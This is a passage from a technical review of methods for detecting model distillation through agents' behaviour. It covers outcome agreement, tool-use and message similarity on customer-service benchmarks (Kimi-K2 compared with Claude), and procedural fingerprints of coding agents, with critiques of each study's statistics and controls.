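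Suppose that every agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, no agent solves another 10, and each agent has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Two unrelated agents would both score about 80% and agree on about 90 tasks, for an adjusted agreement of 0.69. Control models about as accurate as the imitator would agree with the source model just as often, which would show that the agreement comes from task difficulty. An investigator can also restrict the comparison to tasks that some controls solve and others fail. In this example those are the remaining 20 tasks, on which the two agents' adjusted agreement would be zero.

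Human difficulty ratings cannot replace control models. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved, 12 needed changes to ten lines or fewer, and human annotators had estimated that each of these would take under an hour. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10.

Outcomes carry some information about the underlying model. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same scaffold. But changing the scaffold can still change the score enough to limit agreement. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), Qwen3.5 solved 47% of 7,102 programming tasks in one scaffold and 33% in another.

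An agent's repeated runs can differ in outcome as well as in actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times under each setting, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the setup, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between sets of runs. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results differed between attempts on 37% of tasks.

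Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not prevent this. On one task, two such runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens, but one then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The source model's agreement with itself is therefore the standard for pass/fail results too. In *Continue or Restart?*, the intraclass correlation was 0.71 or higher in each of four setups. For pass/fail results, this correlation equals the chance-adjusted agreement between two runs of the same agent. Suppose the source model's agreement is 0.80 with itself, 0.50 with control models, and 0.65 with the imitator. The imitator is then halfway from an unrelated model to a second copy of the source. If the standard were perfect agreement (1), it would be only 30% of the way.

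The source model's self-agreement is an upper limit on its agreement with an imitator only if the imitator is no more consistent than the source. For two models of equal accuracy, the exact limit is the square root of the product of their self-agreements. If the source's self-agreement is 0.80 and the imitator's is 0.95, the limit is 0.87. Measuring this limit therefore requires repeated runs of both models, and small differences in score require many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-percentage-point difference between two agents' scores typically takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference about 36.

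## Comparing tool use in customer-service tasks

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents by the steps they took instead of their results. They had 18 models handle the same customer-service requests and measured how closely each model's tool calls and messages matched those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest match from another company was Kimi-K2 (thinking), made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its tool-use similarity score was 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1.

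The study's central idea is that only optional behavior is informative. An agent can't cancel a flight without calling the cancellation tool, so two agents that both call it may have nothing else in common. Some agents first look up the reservation to double-check it. The task doesn't require this lookup, so two agents that both make it are more likely to have learned the habit from the same source.

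### Required and optional tools

To separate the two kinds of tool, Yang and colleagues take every model that completed a task and look for the tools that all of them used:

mandatory tools for task t = ∩ Tools(M, t), over all models M that completed t.

A task's optional tools are those that some of the successful models used and others did not. Optional-tool agreement between two models is the share of these tools that both used or both skipped, averaged over all tasks with optional tools.

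Suppose four agents complete the airline refund from the first section. All four call get_booking, get_insurance, cancel_booking and issue_refund, so these tools are mandatory. The source model also calls get_fare_rules and send_email. The imitator adds only get_fare_rules, one control model adds only send_email, and another control adds neither. Counting only the optional tools, the source model's agreement is 50% with the imitator, 50% with the first control and 0% with the second. If all six tools counted, the figures would be 83%, 83% and 67%, so even the least similar agent would look fairly close.

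The effect is as visible in real runs. Counting all tools raised agreement with Claude by an average of 12.2 percentage points for three non-Anthropic models. It also reduced the gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 20.8 points to 5.0.

The division depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a fifth agent skips the insurance check and still issues the right refund. The check then becomes optional. Because the first four agents all made it, their agreement rises, from 50% to 67% for the imitator and from 0% to 33% for the second control, so adding an unusual model makes all the others look more alike. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing two models at random, 100 times. The average score of each of the eight models they list fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points, but the ranking stayed the same. Scores are therefore comparable within one pool but not between pools of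 different sizes.

An optional tool can also be one of two alternatives. In the retail tasks, an agent must identify the customer either by email address or by name and postcode. If some agents use one lookup and some use the other, the method counts both as optional and counts a single decision twice. Other optional calls are good practice, such as reading an order before changing it, and developers could independently train their models to make them. So the method weakens the explanation that agents behave alike because a task has only one good path, but doesn't eliminate it.

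### Order and reuse of tool calls

Action Graph Similarity (AGS) is the average of optional-tool agreement and two other scores. To calculate these, the researchers turn each run into a graph with one node per tool call. A sequential edge joins each call to the next, and a dependency edge joins a call to a later one that used its result. To find dependencies, a program looks for values that appear in both a result and a later call's arguments, and a language model then judges whether each value came from that result. A booking number the customer supplied, for example, doesn't count. Humans judged 96% of a sample of 50 dependencies the model had accepted to be correct. The sample doesn't show how many real dependencies the model missed.

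Each run gets three numbers for its sequence habits and three for its dependency patterns:

- Sequence habits: the share of writes (calls that change something) that come directly before a read, the share of writes that come directly after a read, and the share of errors after which the agent retries the same tool.
- Dependency patterns: the share of calls after the first that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls.

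Each task's score is the cosine of the angle between the two agents' sets of three numbers, and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if all three numbers are zero for both agents, and 0 if they are all zero for only one.

Using a cosine inflates the dependency score because a cosine depends only on the proportions of the numbers, not their size. In the six-step airline run, the fare lookup uses the fare type from the booking, the refund uses the price from the booking, and the email uses the refund's reference number. Three of the five calls after the first reuse a result, the longest chain has two links, and one of the two reused results feeds two calls, so the run's numbers are (0.6, 2, 0.5). The quicker agent that skips the fare rules and the email reuses only the price, so its numbers are (0.33, 1, 0). It reuses results about half as often and its chain is half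 as long, yet the two runs score 0.97. Similarly, (0.5, 3, 0.2) and (0.9, 2, 0) score 0.96 even though they differ in every entry.

The scores are high because chain length dominates the calculation. It is a count, while the other two numbers can't exceed 1, so the vectors for nearly all runs point in the same direction. Dividing the chain lengths by 5 would lower the score of the two airline runs from 0.97 to 0.82. In the study, 16 of the 18 models scored 85% or higher on dependency patterns, so a lead of a few points there means little.

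A related problem is that the sequence score is sensitive to whether both agents got far enough to change something. In the two airline runs, neither agent retries or reads after a write, so each run has only one number above zero and their score is exactly 1, even though the first agent reads before a third of its writes and the second before half. An agent that changed nothing and retried nothing would score 0 against either run.

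### Comparing messages by stage

Response Pattern Similarity (RPS) compares the agents' messages and written reasoning. Since two agents may take different numbers of turns, a language model first assigns each piece of text to one of five stages:

1. Authentication: establishing who the customer is.
2. Elicitation: asking for missing details.
3. Execution: using tools to look something up or change it.
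4. Verification: asking the customer to confirm an important change.
5. Notification: reporting the result.

A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads both agents' text from the same stage together with the surrounding tool calls. It scores their similarity from 1 to 5 in style, structure and "alignment" (how the agent's stated intentions relate to its actions), and also gives an overall score. RPS is the average overall score across the stages that both runs contain. Comparing stage by stage roughly halved the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same case, from 0.45–0.56 to 0.23–0.26.

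The judge's instructions reveal that the researchers are looking for signs of distillation, which may lead it to report more copying than a neutral reader would. They describe the judge as an expert in "detecting behavioral fingerprints of model distillation", identify one of the two models as the reference, and call a shared anomaly the strongest sign of distillation. They also allow a high overall score based on a single dimension, but tell the judge to ignore any wording that the agents' own instructions required. The same judge scored all 18 models, so any bias should affect the level of the scores more than their order.

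The judge's individual scores are noisy. When it scored the same 100 stages twice at its default temperature, the two scores were identical 54% of the time and within one point 94% of the time. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the same score as Gemini on 46% of 50 comparisons and was within one point on 94%. Averaging reduces the noise, but Kimi's average over 100 stages still ranged from 3.43 to 3.71 depending on the judge's temperature. Kimi scored higher than GPT-4.1 and an older DeepSeek model at all three temperatures.

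RPS also partly measures competence. In one telecom task, GPT-5 told the customer to use tools that only the agent could use. Claude and Kimi both gave instructions that would work on a real phone. The judge scored Kimi's similarity to Claude at about 3.75 and GPT-5's at 1.50. Any two agents that avoided the mistake would probably have looked alike on this task.

### Results for 18 models

The 150 tasks came from two benchmarks in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. τ-Bench supplied 50 airline and 50 retail tasks, and τ²-Bench supplied 50 telecom tasks. The models came from eight providers and ran with default settings in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The source model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on, meaning it reasoned before answering. Several of the 18 entries are the same model at different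 reasoning settings, and one is Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off.

The scores for ten of the entries were as follows, with all but RPS in percent:

| Model | Optional tools | Sequence | Dependency | AGS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 3.65 |
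| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 78.5 | 2.60 |
| Kimi-K2 (no thinking) | 70.2 | 73.3 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 2.87 |

Kimi-K2 (thinking) is clearly unusual among the models from outside Anthropic, with an AGS six points above the 76.7% average of the other 15. Its lead over that average was 8.2 points in optional tools and 7.1 in dependency patterns, but only 2.6 in sequence habits, where five of the others scored higher than Kimi. Kimi also ranked first among these models on four simpler measures, including the overlap in word pairs. On 50 τ-Bench tasks, Kimi's AGS varied between 81% and 86% as its temperature changed, while DeepSeek-V3-0324's never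 rose above 69%.

The comparison with Anthropic's own models is less reliable. Yang and colleagues emphasize that Kimi scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on optional tools and dependency patterns. But Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off agreed with the thinking version on only 79.1% of optional tools, less than Kimi or GLM-4.6 did, even though it is the same model. Differences of two or three points in this score are evidently weak evidence of ancestry. The study also doesn't report how closely Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on matches itself in repeated runs.

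Moonshot released the non-thinking version of Kimi-K2 in July 2025 and the thinking version in November, so the older model can serve as an earlier checkpoint. Between the two, agreement with Claude on optional tools rose by 12.4 points. Thinking may account for part of this rise, because turning it on raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score on the same measure by 5.7 points. The sequence score fell by 2.5 points, and RPS rose only from 3.46 to 3.65. Kimi already wrote much like Claude in the first version, and most of the later change was in which tools it chose.

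Claude and Kimi both tended to begin messages with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!" and to present results as lists under bold headings, though the instructions required neither. GPT-5 wrote briefly and with little formatting. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had an above-average AGS but one of the lowest RPS scores. The correlation between AGS and RPS was 0.49 across the 16 models from outside Anthropic. Yang and colleagues call the two signals largely independent, but with only 16 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

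### Success, failure and the odd one out

To check whether Kimi resembles Claude merely because both succeed, the researchers split the tasks by outcome and added GPT-5 for comparison:

| Outcome | Pair | Optional tools | Sequence | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Kimi and Claude | 0.661 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| | GPT-5 and Claude | 0.196 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| | Kimi and GPT-5 | 0.143 | 0.912 | 0.882 |
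| Both wrong | Kimi and Claude | 0.355 | 0.829 | 0.953 |
| | GPT-5 and Claude | 0.258 | 0.680 | 0.899 |
| | Kimi and GPT-5 | 0.387 | 0.583 | 0.888 |
| Mixed | Kimi and Claude | 0.414 | 0.572 | 0.917 |
| | GPT-5 and Claude | 0.279 | 0.562 | 0.873 |
| | Kimi and GPT-5 | 0.307 | 0.633 | 0.829 |

When both agents succeeded, Kimi agreed with Claude on optional tools 3.4 times as often as GPT-5 did. However, the three models' pairwise scores for optional tools add up to exactly 1 for each outcome. This happens when the pool contains only these three models, because every optional tool then splits them two against one, so exactly one pair agrees. The scores therefore show how often each model was the odd one out, and they aren't comparable with the 82.6% from the main comparison. On successful tasks, GPT-5 was the odd one out in 66% of cases, Kimi in 20% and Claude in 14%. Unusual tool use by GPT-5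 would produce this result even if Kimi had learned nothing from Claude.

Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as stable across outcomes, but when the agents failed, Kimi agreed more with GPT-5 (0.387) than with Claude (0.355). Sequence habits are better evidence. Agents can fail in many ways, so we might expect those that share a teacher to fail in similar ways. On failed tasks, Kimi and Claude scored 0.829 on sequence habits, well above the other two pairs. On successful tasks, they had the lowest score of the three pairs, though all three were close.

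### A student with a known teacher

The researchers also tested the measures on a student model whose teacher was known. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on 200 airline and retail traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before and after the training, they compared the model with Claude and with DeepSeek-R1, which had contributed no training data. They also calculated similarity from graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one run's graph into the other's. This measure doesn't distinguish mandatory tools from optional ones.

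| Measure | Toward Claude: before | After | Toward R1: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Sequence | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Dependency | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| AGS | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Graph edit similarity | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| RPS | 2.03 | 3.39 | 2.00 | 2.81 |

The student's AGS with its teacher, Claude, rose and its AGS with R1 fell, while its graph edit similarity to both rose by about the same amount. This is the study's best evidence that AGS detects something specific to the source model, because a measure that rises for every competent agent can't identify a teacher. RPS also rose for both models, but more for Claude. The researchers attribute the shared part of the increase to the student becoming more fluent.

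The component scores make the result less clear-cut. Two thirds of the rise in AGS toward Claude, the teacher, came from the dependency score, which also rose toward R1, the control. Optional-tool agreement, the component closest to the study's central idea, rose by only 0.05 toward Claude. The results for Claude and R1 differed mainly because the student's tool choices and sequence habits moved away from R1. An investigator who measured only optional-tool agreement with Claude, without a control, would have seen almost no change.

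This was also an easy test, because the student trained on traces from the benchmark used to test it, and the paper doesn't state whether the test tasks were kept separate. A developer that used Claude's outputs would probably have collected them on other tasks and mixed them with other data. The researchers also didn't train a second student on traces from R1 or GPT-5. If that student had also moved toward Claude, AGS would be measuring good tool use in general. R1's falling score is evidence against this explanation, but it is only one control.

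Yang and colleagues would have preferred to test public models with a documented teacher. The obvious candidates, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, solved too few of these tasks for their traces to be compared. The measures have therefore not been tested on any released model known to be a student.

### What else could explain the likeness

If Kimi had learned from Claude in particular, it should be closer to Claude than to other frontier models. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers calculated AGS with each of two models as the standard:

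| Model | Difference | Toward Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Toward GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 8.6 | 82.1 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 5.8 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| Doubao 1.6 (high) | 4.5 | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.1 | 79.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 2.0 | 75.9 | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2 (no thinking) | 1.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 |

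Yang and colleagues take Kimi's difference as confirmation of "directional behavioral inheritance". But every model in the table was closer to Claude than to GPT-5, so most of the difference may only mean that GPT-5 works in an unusual way. R1's difference was larger than Kimi's, and R1 can't have learned from Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek released R1 eight months before that model came out. A difference of six points can evidently arise without training on Sonnet 4.5's outputs. R1 might have learned from an older Claude model, but the study offers no evidence of that.

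The other baseline is how closely models from the same company match each other. On 50 tasks, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had an AGS of 87.2%, DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 had 86.7%, and R1 and Sonnet 4.5 had 81.1%. The paper's headline result, that models from the same family score 5.9 points higher, compares the average of the first two pairs with the single cross-company pair. The appendix gives lower figures for two of these pairs, apparently on the same 50 tasks, with 82.1% for Opus and Sonnet and 77.9% for R1 and Sonnet. The two figures for Opus and Sonnet differ by 5.1 points, which is nearly as large as the family effect.

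The appendix figures provide more pairs from different families. Excluding Kimi-K2 (thinking), the six models from other companies averaged 75.4% toward Claude, compared with 82.1% for Opus and 81.9% for Kimi. A family effect of roughly six points is therefore plausible, and Kimi is about as close to Sonnet as a model from the same family. This may be because Kimi learned from Claude, but other companies' models might also occasionally reach this level without copying, and six models are too few to show how often.

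Changing the scaffold can shift scores by far more than any of these gaps. In a small test with 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude from ReAct to OpenHands, whose instructions include advice to combine actions and use efficient tools. GPT-5's optional-tool agreement with Claude rose from 0.21 to 0.76, and the average of the three scores rose from 0.65 to 0.88. In the main comparison, Kimi was only 6.6 points closer to Claude than GPT-5 was. All the models used the same scaffold, so the scaffold alone didn't put Kimi ahead, but Kimi's lead might shrink or disappear in a scaffold that specifies more of the agent's behavior. The researchers didn't test Kimi in OpenHands. They chose ReAct because it imposes little on the model, which leaves room for the model's own habits.

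Moonshot's training methods leave several explanations open. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a system that generated tools, agents, tasks and traces on a large scale, with the aim of producing verifiably correct results. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. Such training could instill careful habits, like checking before making a change, without any help from Claude. But some model had to play the agent in the generated traces, and *Born To Be Agentic*, an article on the model's release, notes that Moonshot did not say which one. If it was Claude, the synthetic data was a form of distillation. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that Moonshot gathered millions of Claude's replies, but it bases that claim on account records, not on similarity.

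The paper lists several other limits. The main comparison used one source model, since comparing every pair of the 18 models would have taken 153 runs of the analysis. The tasks cover only three kinds of customer service, all in English. AGS can be used wherever agents call tools, but RPS would need new stages for work such as programming.

Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied to the study. In early 2026, however, its staff answered a Reddit user who asked why the later model Kimi K2.5 sometimes calls itself Claude. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026), they said this happens mainly when the model has no system prompt, and that its training had given extra weight to recent programming data from the internet, in which the name "Claude" is common. They added that K2.5 outperforms Claude on many benchmarks. The training data could explain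 the name, and perhaps some of the phrasing if it included Claude's own replies, but it doesn't obviously explain the choice of optional tools in an airline's booking system. The benchmark results don't rule out distillation, because a student model that also learns from other sources can surpass its teacher.

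## Comparing the working habits of coding agents

A coding agent does much of its work through a single tool, the shell, which it can use to search a codebase, read a file or run tests. Researchers therefore learn less about its habits from tool names than they do for an airline agent. Scaffolds also record the same action in different formats. For both reasons, researchers have to label what each command did before they can compare agents' habits.

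*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten agents this way, using public archives of SWE-bench runs. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a released model with a documented teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The customer-service study had no such model among its 18.

### From traces to procedures

Oderinwale turns each run into a sequence of simple actions, such as search, read, edit, test and submit. Byte-pair encoding then groups actions that often occur together. Language-model developers use the same method to build a vocabulary of tokens from common letter combinations. It has four steps:

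1. Treat each action as a separate entry in the vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of entries occurs side by side, across all runs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new entry and replace it everywhere.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose a run consists of search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit, and "edit, test" is the most frequent pair overall. Merging that pair turns the run into search, read, edit+test, edit+test, submit. A later round may merge the two edit+test entries into a longer one. Oderinwale calls these entries procedures, and calls an agent's stable, distinctive use of them its procedural fingerprint.

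Oderinwale chose a final vocabulary of 192 entries because that size gave the best match between groups of similar runs and the agents that produced them. Choosing it this way favors a vocabulary that tells these ten agents apart, so it may work less well on new ones. But sizes from 128 to 256 did about equally well.

The accompanying software library, ProcGrep, can also search traces. For example, a user can search for every run in which the agent searched the repository, read at least three files within its first eight steps, and submitted its work without running a test. ProcGrep's own matches were the answer key for such queries, so its F1 score was necessarily perfect. Six language models scored at most 0.28. ProcGrep's advantage is that it applies the same rule to every run.

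### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare two agents, Oderinwale calculates how often each uses every entry in the vocabulary. The entropy of such a distribution p, in bits, is

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where the sum runs over all entries v. Entropy is zero if an agent always does the same thing and rises as its behavior becomes more varied. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between agents a and b is the entropy of their average distribution minus the average of their entropies:

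JSD(a, b) = H((pₐ + p_b)/2) − ½H(pₐ) − ½H(p_b).

Two hypothetical agents each have three possible actions: reading a file, editing with the editor tool, and editing with a script. For both, 75% of actions are reads. The first always edits with the tool and the second always uses a script. Each agent's action distribution has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average of the two distributions is 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, with an entropy of 1.06 bits, so the divergence is 0.25 bits.

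The measure runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for agents that have no actions in common. In this example it equals the share of each agent's actions that the other never takes. Many smaller differences in how often the agents take each action can add up to the same value.

### Results for ten agents

A classifier given only the procedures in an unseen run identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. That chance rate is one in nine, so the test probably left out one of the ten agents. Accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points when the training and test runs came from different tasks, so the classifier wasn't just recognizing tasks.

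Oderinwale also lists each agent's most distinctive pair of consecutive actions, with how many times more often than the baseline the agent used it:

| Model | Scaffold | Most distinctive pair | Times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DARS | search → create file | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Moatless | edit → submit | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | Agentless | test → test | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | SWE-agent | create file → test | 9.7 |
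| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent | create file → test | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 | SWE-agent | read → read | 5.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | SWE-agent | create file → edit | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | SWE-agent | create file → edit | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | test → edit | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | SWE-agent | test → edit | 2.5 |

The classifier performed worst on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, with F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. These models come from different companies but have the same distinctive pair, as do GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Oderinwale found that models released around the same time tend to behave alike. Claude 3.7 and its student also share a distinctive pair, but this is weak evidence of copying because the other two matches in the table involve no known distillation.

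The three agents at the top of the table were almost perfectly identifiable, largely because of their scaffolds. Agentless runs the model through a fixed 13-step routine, so its procedures have an entropy of zero. The divergence between the same model in two scaffolds was 0.533, about the same as that between generations of one model family (0.518). The two DeepSeek models each ran in a single scaffold that no other model used, so the model's habits can't be separated from the scaffold's in this data. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) raises the same objection to an earlier study that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3 in Prometheus.

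### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in open-source Python projects and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix them using the SWE-agent scaffold. To produce the student, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,016 successful runs. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%, compared with 58.2% for the teacher, Claude. They excluded all the projects that SWE-bench draws on, so the student could not have memorized the teacher's solutions to the test tasks.

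The divergence between student and teacher was 0.250, the lowest of any pair and about half the divergence between generations of one model family. Oderinwale says this is three times the floor of about 0.08, which is presumably the divergence between two samples of runs by the same agent. By this measure, the student is much closer to its teacher than other Claude models are, but still distinguishable from it.

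The two agents seem to have worked on different tasks. Oderinwale labels the runs as SWE-bench Verified, but the teacher succeeded in 144 of its 284 runs (50.7%), and 144 is exactly 48% of 300. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published score is 48% on SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 tasks. The figures for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o in SWE-agent also match their Lite scores. The student has 499 runs, too many for Lite. Different tasks would normally make two agents look less alike, so the true divergence may be below 0.25.

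The shared scaffold could explain some of the similarity between teacher and student. Yang, Lieret and colleagues ran both with the same three tools and the same task prompt. The prompt includes instructions to write a script that reproduces the bug and then run it, which would appear in a trace as "create file → test", the distinctive pair of actions that teacher and student share. It is also unsurprising that the student uses all the teacher's action types, since both have the same tools.

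The prompt can't fully explain the habit of trying to reproduce the bug, which evidently came at least partly from the teacher's traces. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also trained smaller students on Claude runs with different kinds of bug report. When the reports included a failing test, Claude tended to skip the reproduction script. The student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary reports.

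Oderinwale's study doesn't include a comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder before the training, so it can't show how much of the likeness the training caused. It also covers only one distilled pair, although a second was available. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the same 5,016 runs and solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

Students of other teachers would also be useful controls. In *MAGA* (2026), for example, a single student agent that operates graphical interfaces learned from a different teacher in each domain. On 900 single-step tasks, 61.5% of its actions matched the teacher for that domain and 14.8% matched only one of the other teachers.

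The student's learned skills may also depend on the scaffold. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), SWE-agent-LM-32B outperformed the original Qwen model at writing Python methods inside SWE-agent, but not outside it.

### Mimicry and success

The student's actions were less varied than the teacher's, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. If this figure is based on the same vocabulary as the teacher's 5.14 bits, the student's behavior was as varied as an even choice among about 27 procedures, compared with 35 for the teacher. Oderinwale also reports that the student had lower entropy and was more like its teacher when it succeeded, and suggests that mimicry could improve distilled models.

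The evidence for this is weak. Passing runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's tool signatures and failing runs 0.193, and the paper gives no confidence interval or significance test. At a success rate of 40%, the comparison involves about 200 passing and 300 failing runs. If the two figures are averages over runs, the 0.011 gap would be statistically significant only with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.06 or less.

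Even a real gap could come from task difficulty, since a hard task could cause the student both to fail and to depart from its teacher's habits. On tasks that both models solved, Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that the student averaged 24.8 steps and Claude 25.6. When the student got stuck, it tended to loop. More than 25% of its runs contained a streak of at least ten uses of the same command, usually to view parts of a file, compared with under 4% of Claude's. The student saw only its five most recent tool results, which may have contributed to the looping. Runs with streaks of ten failed 89% of the time.

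To break the student's loops, Yang, Lieret and colleagues changed the scaffold to warn it about repetition and, if the repetition continued, to resample its next action. Repetition fell sharply, but the success rate slipped to 38.4%. They suggest that loops are a symptom of difficulty.

Copying a teacher's habits can even make a student worse. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), students learned well from successful runs by Claude and Qwen3-235B but got worse after training on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. o3-mini's student learned to produce turns of pure reasoning and never called a tool. Joining each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it fixed the problem.

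Oderinwale also tested whether a run's outcome can be predicted from the most similar other run. The best measure calculated directly from the traces was overlap in structural patterns, with an F1 score of 0.347, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for a randomly chosen run. A classifier using a language model's judgments scored from 0 to 0.363, depending on the model. The agents' written plans and descriptions predicted outcomes no better than chance. The test used 289 runs, a count that matches only Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, which solved 23.9% of its tasks. If the test used those runs, predicting success every time would have scored 0.386, higher than any similarity measure based on the traces.

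More specific features of a trace do correlate with success. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successful and failed runs, controlling for difficulty, and found consistent differences in how agents ordered reading, patching and validation. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They found that the files an agent opened or changed were only weakly related to whether it succeeded, while the functions it changed and how it finished were more strongly related.

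### Different models in the same scaffold

Researchers need to run many models in one scaffold to learn whether models have habits of their own. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 runs by 125 configurations, each a particular combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to public code. A rule-based program labeled each action, and its main labels matched the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time.

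They summarized each configuration in eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent exploring and how often it stopped without a passing test. The summary left out tool names and success rates. They calculated it separately for two halves of the code repositories, then matched each configuration's summary from one half to the closest summary from the other. The match was the same configuration 85.1% of the time among 111 candidates, compared with 0.9% by chance. The rate was 85.5% among the 107 configurations that used the same generic scaffold, so the result doesn't depend on differences between scaffolds. The configurations may have attempted different mixes of tasks, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

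The study found that 58 of 60 pairs of configurations with the same scaffold and nearly equal success rates differed clearly on at least three of six measures of working style. To measure how much an agent differs from itself, the researchers split repeated runs of one configuration into two halves. The halves differed clearly on at least three measures only 0.78% of the time.

Some habits separated the model families better than others. These are the results in the generic scaffold, in percent:

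| Model | File reads by line range | Edits by Python script | Tests in quiet mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 4.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 4.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 7.7 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 87.4 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4 | 72.1 | 99.4 |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude became much more like GPT in how it read files and ran tests. Those two habits alone might suggest copying, but both companies may have trained their models to work efficiently in a terminal. The two families still differed clearly in their use of Python scripts to edit files. It would be stronger evidence of copying if an imitator adopted a habit like this one, which other capable models do without.

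The scaffold and settings can change such habits a lot. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the scaffold's own editing tool in the generic scaffold and 92% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort tested and 66.8% at the highest. The scaffold has less effect on success rates, which depend mostly on the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in coding agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the combination, based on models that ran in at least two scaffolds.

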